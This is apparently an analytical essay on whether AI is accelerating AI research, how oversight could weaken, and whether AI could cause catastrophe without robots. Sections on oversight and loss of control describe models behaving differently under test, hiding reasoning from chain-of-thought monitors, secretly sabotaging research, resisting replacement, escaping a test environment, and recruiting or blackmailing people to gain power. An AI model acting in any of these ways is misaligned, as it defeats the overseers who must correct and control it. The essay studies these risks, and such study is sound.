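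A test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, shows the difference between competent work and new ideas. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers had cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training further. The best two achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that people had spent roughly $2,500 per 1%, so using AI wasn't cheaper.

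Newer models have since replaced all six, and the results of another test are very different. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic regularly asks its models to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. The starting points probably explain the difference. Anthropic's code must have had a lot of waste, while the volunteers had already removed most of theirs. AI research includes both kinds of work, and as AI removes the waste, the remaining work should become more like the volunteers' problem.

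In *AGI is still 30 years away*, an interview with Patel, Besiroglu makes a broader objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion. He compares it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance, and cheap power alone would not have transformed the economy. This is a good reason to doubt that clever software would quickly transform everything else, but a weaker one to doubt that AI could speed up AI research, which needs far fewer things from the outside world.

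METR looked for such limits inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and found no evidence of any that would block further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the limits changed several times during the work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the limits from the public version, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

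### How much of the work AI already does

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it. METR pays professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI, fits a curve to the AI's successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

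OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. IFP cites a doubling time of roughly seven months.

A 16-hour horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an AI can work alone. The professionals start each task with as little background as a new employee, so someone who knew the project would often finish sooner. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and METR found in earlier work that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole.

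Real research is messier, and the figures for it are lower. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So on the company's own work, the agents reach a 50% success rate only on tasks that would take a person a few hours at most. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

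In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue against forecasts of fast progress. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

Naam is right that the benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in a real workplace. But closing a 33-fold gap would take only about five doublings, or about three years at the rate IFP cites, and less if the pace has picked up. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly than the benchmarks from June to October. Real progress might be slow, or researchers might have given the agents harder and vaguer tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed, and nobody outside the company can correct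 for it.

The amount of work AI does has grown more clearly than its success rate. By October, OpenAI's agents were putting in 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Infobae reports that Claude led 26% of AI research and development at Anthropic in August, meaning that it could do most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without a person.

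### Whether progress has accelerated

Progress hasn't necessarily sped up by nearly as much. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher works only twice as fast. If AI takes over 80% of the work at ten times human speed, the gain is about 3.6 times, because the remaining 20% takes as long as before. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) makes the related point that the tasks AI can't do will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

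Code is the easiest output to count. Anthropic reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put the figure into several standard economic models and found that all of them implied a researcher was more than twice as productive. This result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which may be too generous because AI often writes long code. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Even if it holds, a company whose researchers are each twice as productive may not progress twice as fast, because they all share the same chips.

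Asking people how much AI helps them is even less reliable. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later update, METR (2026) estimated that returning programmers were 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, though both uncertainty ranges include no gain. The true gain could be much larger, because the programmers and tasks that dropped out of the experiment may be the ones AI helped most.

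Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Anthropic's employees estimated speedups of up to 12 times in informal polls that October, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

The best evidence of actual acceleration comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress roughly doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

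Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. AP reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which finds that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings could be partly right, because money also buys staff and experiments.

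There are other reasons for caution. The index covers well-specified tasks that are easy to grade, so it may miss slower progress elsewhere. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make its later pace look faster. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's gains came from catching up with its rivals. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish's explanation that publishing the details "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". That reason is sensible, but withholding the details makes the claim very hard to check.

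Figures for the whole industry are less dramatic. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether steady or accelerating curves best predicted the next results on four measures, and found that three had accelerated. The change came in 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of older kinds of model. So that acceleration came from a new way of training and running AI, before AI did much AI research. IFP adds that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's testing had shown no later speedup.

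OpenAI's progress looks closer to Epoch AI's figures than to Anthropic's. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's data, puts the company's progress since August 2025 at 16.4 index points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the period since late 2024. By Naam's rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, this is 3.3 doublings a year instead of 2.8. The 17% increase in the yearly rate looks small beside an 11-fold rise in agents' working hours, though the comparison is a little unfair because most of that rise came at the end of the period and the models resulting from that work may not be finished.

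Unreleased models, which METR's estimate for Anthropic includes, may explain some of the disagreement between METR and Epoch AI. Mowshowitz concedes that a reasonable person looking only at the public models could see one jump and no lasting change of pace. Overall, AI is likely speeding up research at Anthropic, though it is fairly uncertain by how much. The evidence does not yet show a general acceleration across the industry.

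A confirmed doubling at Anthropic also wouldn't show that r is above 1, because a one-off rise in research effort speeds up progress even when r is low. To estimate r, researchers would need to see whether the pace keeps rising as each new model takes over the work, which requires several generations of models and honest figures for compute.

### Forecasts of full automation

Developers expect to automate AI research soon. Besides OpenAI's target of March 2028, Lermen cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that AI research would run with no human involvement by the end of 2028. In a simple METR forecast cited by IFP, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

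These companies profit when investors believe in rapid progress, which is a reason to trust their predictions less. But they also have access to models that nobody else has seen, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July 2026 letter on pacing automated AI development. In Patel's 2025 interview, Erdil and Besiroglu predicted that AI would match people in all areas in 2045 or later. The time horizon was then a few hours at most, and a date that late is now hard to defend for AI research, though less so for the economy as a whole.

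IFP points out that full automation might not speed up progress. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, a fully automated company would need millions of AI researchers just to keep up the current trend.

### Less time to prepare

Faster progress matters most for safety when defences can't keep up with it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos models brought a significant jump in AI's ability to both attack and protect computer systems. Suppose hospitals and power companies need six months to adapt to such a jump. They would be exposed half the time if jumps came once a year, but all the time if jumps came every three months, because each jump would arrive before they had adapted to the last. IFP considers a more extreme case in which jumps come every week or every day.

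AI would speed up defence too. It can find a flaw in a program and write the repair within minutes. But a hospital still has to choose a safe time to take its systems down and install the repair, and vaccine researchers still have to wait to see who in a trial falls ill. The danger is therefore greatest where an attack needs only information and the defence needs physical work. Biology is the clearest example. IFP notes that current models can design working viral genomes and beat human virologists on questions about laboratory problems.

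### Weaker oversight

Lermen estimates that ten thousand automated researchers, each writing 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second, would produce roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, or one ten-thousandth as much. If the number of agents grew with the world's compute, the same thousand people could read only a millionth of the output after four years.

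The calculation is sound, but oversight has never required reading everything. No manager at a large company reads every line of code, and most of what an agent writes while it works is dull. Reviewers could read a sample, which would work well for common faults but would probably miss rare ones. Suppose that ten of a million changes to a training system contain a hidden flaw, and that reviewers check one change in every 10,000. They will look at 100 changes and have about a 0.1% chance of seeing even one of the ten.

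Companies would therefore need other AI systems to decide what people should look at. These monitors often rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Lermen lists several ways this monitoring could fail. A model's written reasoning may leave out what drives its behaviour, and an AI researcher told to make models more efficient might replace it with something people can't read. People also stop checking a system once it has been right for a while.

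Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. Lermen reports that in tests of Claude Mythos, tools that read the model's internal activity found signs that it had recognised the test in 29% of transcripts, but it mentioned this in only about 1%. A reviewer who relied on the model's written reasoning would have missed nearly all of these cases.

One response is to automate safety research as well. Lermen doubts that it would keep up, because a company can score a model's coding far more easily than its honesty. IFP describes an experiment that provides some evidence against this. Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement on an open problem in AI safety, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar time of five to seven days. But that problem came with a score to improve. Lermen's argument seems right about work that a computer can't grade, which includes a good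 deal of safety research, such as deciding how an AI should behave when two people with authority over it disagree.

### Loss of control

When a model behaves badly today, its developer can retrain it, switch it off or go back to an earlier version. Lermen's worst case is a system with bad goals that is capable enough to prevent all three. It might hide its intentions until people depend on it, or stop them from replacing it.

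Human researchers could also build such a system, but automated research makes it more likely. People may have too little time to learn from a model they can control before there is one they can't. A model that helps train its successor can also pass on its faults, accidentally or deliberately. For example, if it slightly favors training data that rewards flattery, the next model may flatter more and choose even more of that data. A company would use its most capable models for its own research first, where few outsiders can see them.

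In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, which shows that containment can fail but not that people would be unable to recover. For a loss of control to be permanent, the system must also have harmful goals, reviewers must miss them, and the system must be able to withstand everything people do once they notice. Faster research makes reviewers more likely to miss harmful goals and may lead sooner to a system that can withstand people's response. It has less effect on whether the system has harmful goals in the first place, because working quickly does not make a well-trained model's goals harmful.

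### Concentrated power

Even AI that did exactly what its owners asked could be dangerous if very few people owned it. If software becomes twice as good every six months, a company with a six-month lead has software twice as good as its nearest rival's. If doubling takes six weeks, the same lead makes its software about 16 times as good. IFP worries that the gap between what a company uses internally and what it sells to the public would widen in the same way, and that the company could use this gap to gain economic power or an advantage in hacking or persuasion.

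A company that needs few human researchers also has few employees who could refuse to take part or warn the public. IFP calls the risk speculative. Rivals could narrow the gap by hiring staff, stealing models or training their own on the leader's outputs. They would also be automating their own research. The risk is most serious if r is well above 1, because a small lead would then grow before anyone could copy the leader's work.

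### Would an AI want to build its successor?

These dangers depend on AI being willing to do this research. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. Salib, a law professor, allows that an AI's "wants" and "fears" may be metaphors, but his argument depends only on the AI acting as though it had them.

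People worry that a highly capable AI might have different goals from theirs and compete with them for resources. Salib argues that an AI faces the same problem if it builds a more capable AI. In one example, an AI whose goal is to make paper clips builds a stronger system to collect steel, and the new system takes apart the computers that the old one runs on. Giving the new system the same goal might not help, because the two would still be rivals if each got credit only for the paper clips it made itself.

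Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise that a successor could be dangerous, and to give a successor the right goals. If it can improve itself before it can recognise the danger, it may go ahead. If it recognises the danger but can't yet control the successor's goals, it should stop. Salib thinks this second order is much more likely, because humans already see the danger and still can't give AIs the right goals. He also argues that AI systems could cooperate to avoid an arms race with each other. He predicts that progress will level off for a time around human ability, at least if the choice is left to AIs.

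So far, companies decide whether to train another model, whatever their AI agents might want. An agent at OpenAI or Anthropic gets a task, such as repairing a piece of training code. Salib concedes that people might build superintelligent AI without any help from AI, and they can certainly do it with help from AI that has no say in whether it gets built. The agents' rising success rates at both companies show no sign of widespread reluctance to do this work, though current models may not yet be the kind Salib has in mind.

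A reluctant AI could slow a company down only by refusing the work or doing it badly on purpose. The company would soon notice open refusal, and could retrain the model or use another. Secret sabotage might work for longer, but an AI that secretly sabotages its developer's research is already partly out of control, so sabotage is an odd thing to rely on for safety.

Salib's argument would be stronger if people one day let AI make the decisions about AI research as well as do the work. An AI in charge of its own development might pause for the reasons he gives, and the pause could be valuable. But it would last only until the AI learned how to give a successor its own goals. If those goals were bad for people, the AI would resume development when people most needed it to stop.

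## Could AI cause a catastrophe without robots?

An AI that escaped its developer's control would still run on computers that people power, cool and repair. If it needed robots to cause a catastrophe, governments could guard against both risks by limiting robots. Fewer machines would be able to injure people, and a dangerous AI produced by automated research would need human help to cause a catastrophe. If software is enough, the same limits would prevent some accidents but leave the main danger of AI-assisted AI research in place.

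### Three outcomes

The word "catastrophe" covers outcomes that require very different amounts of physical power:

- Mass harm. AI contributes to a disaster that kills a great many people, but the survivors can rebuild.
- Lasting loss of human control. People stay alive, perhaps comfortably, but can no longer correct or replace the AI systems that make the important decisions.
- Extinction with AI surviving. Everyone dies, and the AI carries on.

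Sienicki and Sienicki point out that extinction needs a separate argument, because people live in many places and conditions and some of them would adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody would stop the disaster or live through it. People could also lose control without a disaster, by handing decisions to AI one at a time until they had no realistic way to take them back.

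In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team began with the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI a clear extinction threat, but concluded that causing extinction would be immensely hard but not impossible. An AI would need the goal of causing it, control of key physical systems, and the ability to win people's help while hiding what it was doing. Robots matter most for the last requirement, which is that the AI keep operating without people, since it would still have to kill the last survivors after society had begun to collapse.

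### How software could be enough

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, think that the lack of a body would hardly limit it. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, an online supplement to the book, they write that an AI could get people to act for it by paying, tricking or blackmailing them, or simply by asking, much as crime bosses have run their empires from prison. It could do anything online that a remote worker or a hacker can do. It could also take over existing robots, or companies might put it in charge of them.

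The best evidence offered that AI could cause a catastrophe without robots concerns its ability to persuade people. When OpenAI switched off its GPT-4o model, many users demanded it back, although the model had only flattered them and wasn't trying to recruit anyone. A system that set out to win supporters could presumably win more. But asking a company to restore a product is a small favour, and it doesn't show how many people would break the law for an AI.

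Holden Karnofsky's version of the argument doesn't require AI to be cleverer than people. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more servers and recruit human allies. Karnofsky argues that unplugging the servers might not stop them, because some copies could be running on property their allies had rented, or hiding on a company's own servers while appearing to do their jobs. His estimate depends on a forecast of computing costs, and he simply assumes that the copies would work together against people.

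Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years, doubts that an AI could build an army even with a trillion dollars and a million virtual workers. In the comments of his newsletter, Understanding AI, he argues that it would need permits for its factories, and that local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Factory workers would see what they were making, and some would tell the government. On an empty island, the AI would have to build ports and airports first. Secret workshops could make small arms, but a global war also requires heavy equipment.

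This is a good objection to scenarios where an AI builds its own army, but it is weaker when the AI uses what people have already built. One of Lee's readers points out that warehouse staff follow packing instructions from software and drivers follow directions from a map app. People who don't know they are helping an AI cause harm have no reason to call the police. Lee replied that he had trouble seeing how anyone gets from traffic jams to taking over the world. That's fair, but mass harm doesn't require taking over the world. A long failure of the power or food supply could kill many people, even if the AI built no new machines.

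Control may not require an army either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes AI agents that make themselves essential to power grids, financial systems and people's private lives, which makes them harder to switch off. A government might still be able to shut them down, but it would have to accept blackouts and frozen bank accounts.

### Why AI would still need people

Lee's main argument is that AI depends on people for physical work. He writes that few if any robots can fix overhead power lines or underground cables, or replace failing servers. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the US think tank CSIS, makes a similar point about construction. American data centres can't open without electricians, pipefitters and welders, and an electricians' union wants to bring more than 100,000 new people into the trade.

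An AI that killed everyone would therefore kill the people who keep it running. AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI, considers the reply that a capable enough AI could learn to do this work itself. Perhaps it could, but it couldn't be sure without first testing its whole supply chain. Without those tests, its survival would depend on skills it had never used. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, reports that some people expect superintelligence to arrive before AI can sustain itself. They draw the optimistic conclusion that if civilisation collapsed, the AI would stop running and some humans would survive.

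The argument only works for an AI that wants to survive and judges its own position correctly. An AI that overestimated its robots could kill the people who maintain it while it still needed them. Turchin adds in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI could kill everyone and itself without robots. It could also keep people alive and rule over them without robots. Only an AI that meant to rule a world without people would need machines to replace them.

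Turchin thinks the AI would be most exposed while it was building those machines. An ordinary robot economy would have to grow to about the size of today's world economy, and other countries could see it and attack before the AI had finished. So in his scenario, the AI first gains power in one country with the help of people there. Although Turchin is arguing that robots are important, his scenario has people losing control of a country before most of the robots exist.

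An AI that had secured control would be in no hurry to carry out the rest of its plan, as Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's team, points out. It could use people as its workforce in the meantime. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that human labour directed by AI will be the first stage of an industrial explosion, in which automated factories and robots build more of themselves ever faster. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who puts an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and human extinction 10 to 20 years away. These are one person's guesses, but it makes sense that extinction would come later, since people can come to depend on AI much faster than anyone can build a robot workforce.

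### Forecasts of self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls AI that no longer needs people "self-sufficient". *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a January post from her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, proposes a test: whether AI systems and their machines could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To pass, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into chips, run power stations and repair whatever broke. An AI with all the necessary skills would still fail without enough robots. Cotra doubts that this shortage would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own work.

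She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee and Cotra explained their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an interview in Asterisk magazine. Lee starts from the premise that machines take longer to spread than people expect. Six years earlier, he had written about Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that carried lunch around a university. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. Cotra expects AI to become much more intelligent over the decade, which would make past robots a poor guide.

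### Hands and repairs

Lee doubts that today's humanoids have good enough bodies. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force, and the human hand is full of touch sensors. Cotra thinks robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do.

*The AI industrial explosion part 5* supports her by pointing out that some people who have lost an arm farm, weld and work in construction with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch. A clever enough controller can therefore do a lot with a poor hand, though the roboticist Rodney Brooks may be right that robots will not match human dexterity without something like the hand's 17,000 touch receptors.

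The article also uses US job data to estimate how much manual work would be needed in a hypothetical economy that does little except produce more chips and robots. Only 33% of the tasks require movement and manual dexterity. More than half are either unnecessary or could be done remotely, and the rest consist of operating machines, reading instruments and inspecting things. These figures assume that AI can already do nearly any remote job.

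Recent evidence on robot hands is mixed. *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* (Wang, 2026) reports that competition among Chinese suppliers is lowering prices, but that developers have yet to show the hands can do factory work reliably at a competitive cost. The Chinese company ROBOTERA (2026) announced in November that a robot with its five-fingered hands and an Nvidia model had succeeded at three tasks 60–80% of the time. One task involved striking a match, lighting a lamp and putting the match in water. That takes impressive dexterity, but the success rate is too low for work such as an electrician's.

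Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. He is more worried about reliability. With the right inputs, a human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger, while a robot that has to go back to the factory every week isn't worth buying.

Frequent breakdowns would be an even bigger problem for a robot workforce with no human mechanics. Suppose each robot breaks down after seven days of work. If a repair, including making the spare part, takes one robot-day, the fleet spends a seventh of its time on upkeep, and if it takes seven, the fleet has no time left to run a power station. Maintenance and repair jobs account for only about 6% of all the tasks, by the estimates in *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, but they are particularly hard to automate because breakdowns are irregular and often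 happen in cramped places.

There is little evidence on how long humanoid robots last. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen that load parts at a Chinese bearing factory. They take 35 to 40 seconds per part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker, and succeed more than 98% of the time. The article also reports that they meet the required standard for time between failures. But after a year they had loaded only about 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours of work. One robot working at normal speed would load that many in about 625 hours, so the 1,000 hours are probably the total for the whole group, or roughly two working weeks per robot. That is far too little to show how reliable they would be over ten years.

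According to the same article's forecast, humanoids will need at least eight more years before they do the wiring, welding and painting in car production. If so, Cotra's ten years leave very little time for robots to handle mines and power lines as well, unless smarter AI shortens the wait, as she expects.

### Scale and know-how

Cotra asks whether, once good robots exist and production is doubling every year, forecasters should extend the trend, as they might with solar panels. Lee accepts this for manufacturing cost, which falls predictably as output grows, but not for reliability. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. He would allow 10 to 20 years between a good prototype and 100 million or more affordable robots. By contrast, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks superintelligent AI would convert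 car factories and create a robot economy within months, according to Luisa Rodriguez's introduction to a podcast interview with him.

Lee also says that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would change his mind. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* reports that manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. By Lee's test, that counts against his forecast, although shipments don't show how many of the robots do useful work. The article also describes robotic arms that plug memory cards and cooling fans into running servers, so Lee's remark about replacing failing servers is starting to look dated.

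A robot workforce would also have to know what to do. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on what particular workers know about particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, or that AI will be good enough to work it out by trial and error.

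The profit motive is strong for chips, since AI companies want more than the factories can make. The interviewer, Clara Collier, points out that it is weaker for the thousands of obscure products further up the supply chain. For those products, Cotra's argument relies on general-purpose robots that could learn almost any job. But learning by trial and error takes time, and an AI without people would have to finish before its existing chips and power stations wore out.

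Self-sufficient AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine a superintelligent AI directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological, self-replicating machines, and she thinks it is hard to argue that this is very unlikely. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. *Contra EY*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that AI would need people to carry out its real-world research until such machines exist.

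### How many workers an AI would need

An AI could escape human control well before it could do without people entirely. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are necessary to sustain today's AI. An AI that depended on that many people would need the cooperation of a large part of society. She points out that if a few thousand were enough, it could rely on a small group that it had coerced or that was willing to help.

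Lee expects that AI could run a society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He thinks AI would still need tens of millions of people, because companies will mostly buy specialised robots that do 95–99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest. Those remaining tasks are spread all over the world and need someone on site, for example at a mine in Chile. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots would need only thousands of people.

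Neither of them has good data. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole process of making and powering AI and track how many people it still needs. This count could be more useful than a forecast date because it would show people becoming less necessary while they could still do something about it.

### What limits on robots could do

Some of Lee's readers want to keep AI dependent on people. One suggests banning robots with human-level dexterity to "make sure the computers still need us to maintain them". Another would allow repair robots if a person on site controlled them, with up to ten robots per operator. The ban would be easier to enforce, because inspectors can judge a robot's dexterity more easily than they can tell whether it has a wireless connection. But it would have to apply worldwide, and every country would have a strong economic reason to break it. Its proponent admits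 the cost would be huge. Lee prefers to keep AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure.

Limits on robots would help least against mass harm, because an AI, or a person using one, could cause it through computer networks or with human help. Robots add other ways to cause it, especially if an attacker takes over a whole fleet, so limits would still help a little. Lee's rule would probably help more, because it also covers power grids and weapons that aren't robots.

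People could also lose control of AI without any robots, but robots would make the loss much harder to reverse. As long as an AI relies on millions of workers, they can refuse to work, provided they can coordinate and can live without the services it runs. The best argument for limiting robots is that every job they take over makes such a refusal less effective.

AI would need robots, or something else that can do their work, to survive human extinction. A strict enough limit on robots could in principle prevent that outcome, but only as long as people could enforce it. An AI that had already taken control could lift the limit and have people build the robots.

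## Which would come first, faster AI research or robots that build robots?

How long AI will need people depends partly on which of two feedback loops takes off first. In one, AI helps to make better AI. In the other, robots build factories that make more robots, until the physical economy can grow without human workers. By late 2026 the first loop is clearly further along. AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, while the humanoid robots in a Chinese bearing factory take more than twice as long as a skilled worker on each part. But the lead may not last, because AI research could stall for lack of chips, and robots could keep spreading without any sudden leap in AI.

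### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In a 2025 research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how an industrial explosion might unfold, starting with human workers who take directions from AI. A worker might wear a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI follow the job and advise on the next step, and the AI would use what it learns to reorganise the whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar guess that physical output could rise about tenfold in this stage. Individual workers would become twice as productive, better management would triple firms' productivity, and the manual workforce would double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over. A doubling of the manual workforce looks too high for countries where most people already do manual work, and many workers would resent taking orders from an AI.

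Human bodies limit how far this can go, so in the second stage robots replace human workers. The explosion starts when the whole collection of robots and factories can make more of everything in it, including the robots. No single robot would have to copy itself. One factory might make motors, another the machines that wind the motors, and a third the steel for both. Many of the first robots might be humanoid, because today's equipment is built for human hands, but later ones could take whatever shape suited the job.

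In the third stage the machines become very small. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface for their weight and can take in material more quickly. Bacteria can double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that physical production might eventually double in days or weeks. The animals show that something with a brain can copy itself that quickly, but unlike robots, they don't need chip factories to do it.

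### Why the robots would come later

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion because thinking is easier to automate than physical work. AI research covers a fairly narrow range of tasks, takes place entirely on computers, and produces many documents and programs that AI can learn from. Data on physical work is expensive to collect because somebody has to do the work in front of a sensor.

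They give two reasons why it would also be slower. The first is that robot technology improves more slowly. By their estimates, AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years, and robots take one to four years. These ranges overlap, so this reason is not very strong by itself.

The second reason is better. Once a company has trained a model, it can run millions of copies on chips it already owns. If an engineer finished a perfect humanoid tomorrow, making millions of copies would still take years. Factories also take longer to build than models take to train.

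None of this applies to the first stage, which needs only clever AI and cooperative workers. Physical output could therefore start to rise soon after AI became good enough, well before robots could replace the workers.

### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

To estimate how quickly robots could multiply, Davidson and Hadshar imagine humanoids that can do any physical job and cost about $100,000 each. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with expert AI control, might do twice as much per hour. It would then do $240,000 worth of work a year and repay its cost in five months. If each robot spent those five months helping to make another, the number of robots would double.

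That is too fast, because the $100,000 covers only a small part of the factory's cost. Suppose a factory's owners normally recover its cost over ten years. If the robot population doubles every year, the economy needs a second set of factories within a year, so the robots have to cover the full cost in one year instead of ten. The factory's share of each robot's price therefore rises tenfold.

If factories account for a fifth of the $100,000 price, robots can pay for themselves and the new factories in about 13 months. This rises to about 19 months if factories account for half the price, and about two years if they account for all of it. These figures match Davidson and Hadshar's range of one to two years. They then lower their estimate to about a year or less by assuming that half of a robot's cost pays for human thinking that AI could do almost for free.

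Their second method uses factory data directly. In 2022, US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to produce as much value as their buildings and equipment were worth. (The note gives both figures in billions, which can't be right, since the roughly 13 million US manufacturing workers would then each produce about $200 a year. The ratio is the same either way.) Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make this two to four times faster, which again gives a year or less.

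They are less sure of the answer than two matching estimates might suggest. The main text estimates that the first doublings would take around a year each, but the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and fast-selling goods such as solar panels and smartphones have doubled about every two years.

The payback calculation also leaves out wear, which could slow growth a great deal. Suppose robots could double in a year if they never broke. If they last ten years on average, doubling takes about 14 months. If they last only two years, most of the new robots replace old ones and doubling takes more than three and a half years. So reliability, which Timothy B. Lee worries about, affects how fast a robot economy could grow as well as when it could begin.

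Growth should speed up as manufacturers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the record of other industries that robots would double in number between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. If it takes three doublings and the first takes a year, each later doubling takes 79% as long as the one before, and a thousandfold increase takes a little over four years instead of the ten it would take at a constant growth rate.

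### Counting the whole supply chain

Factories also depend on mines, power stations and roads, which neither of these methods counts properly. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes them by using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief invented the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 prediction of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was right to within a couple of percentage points.

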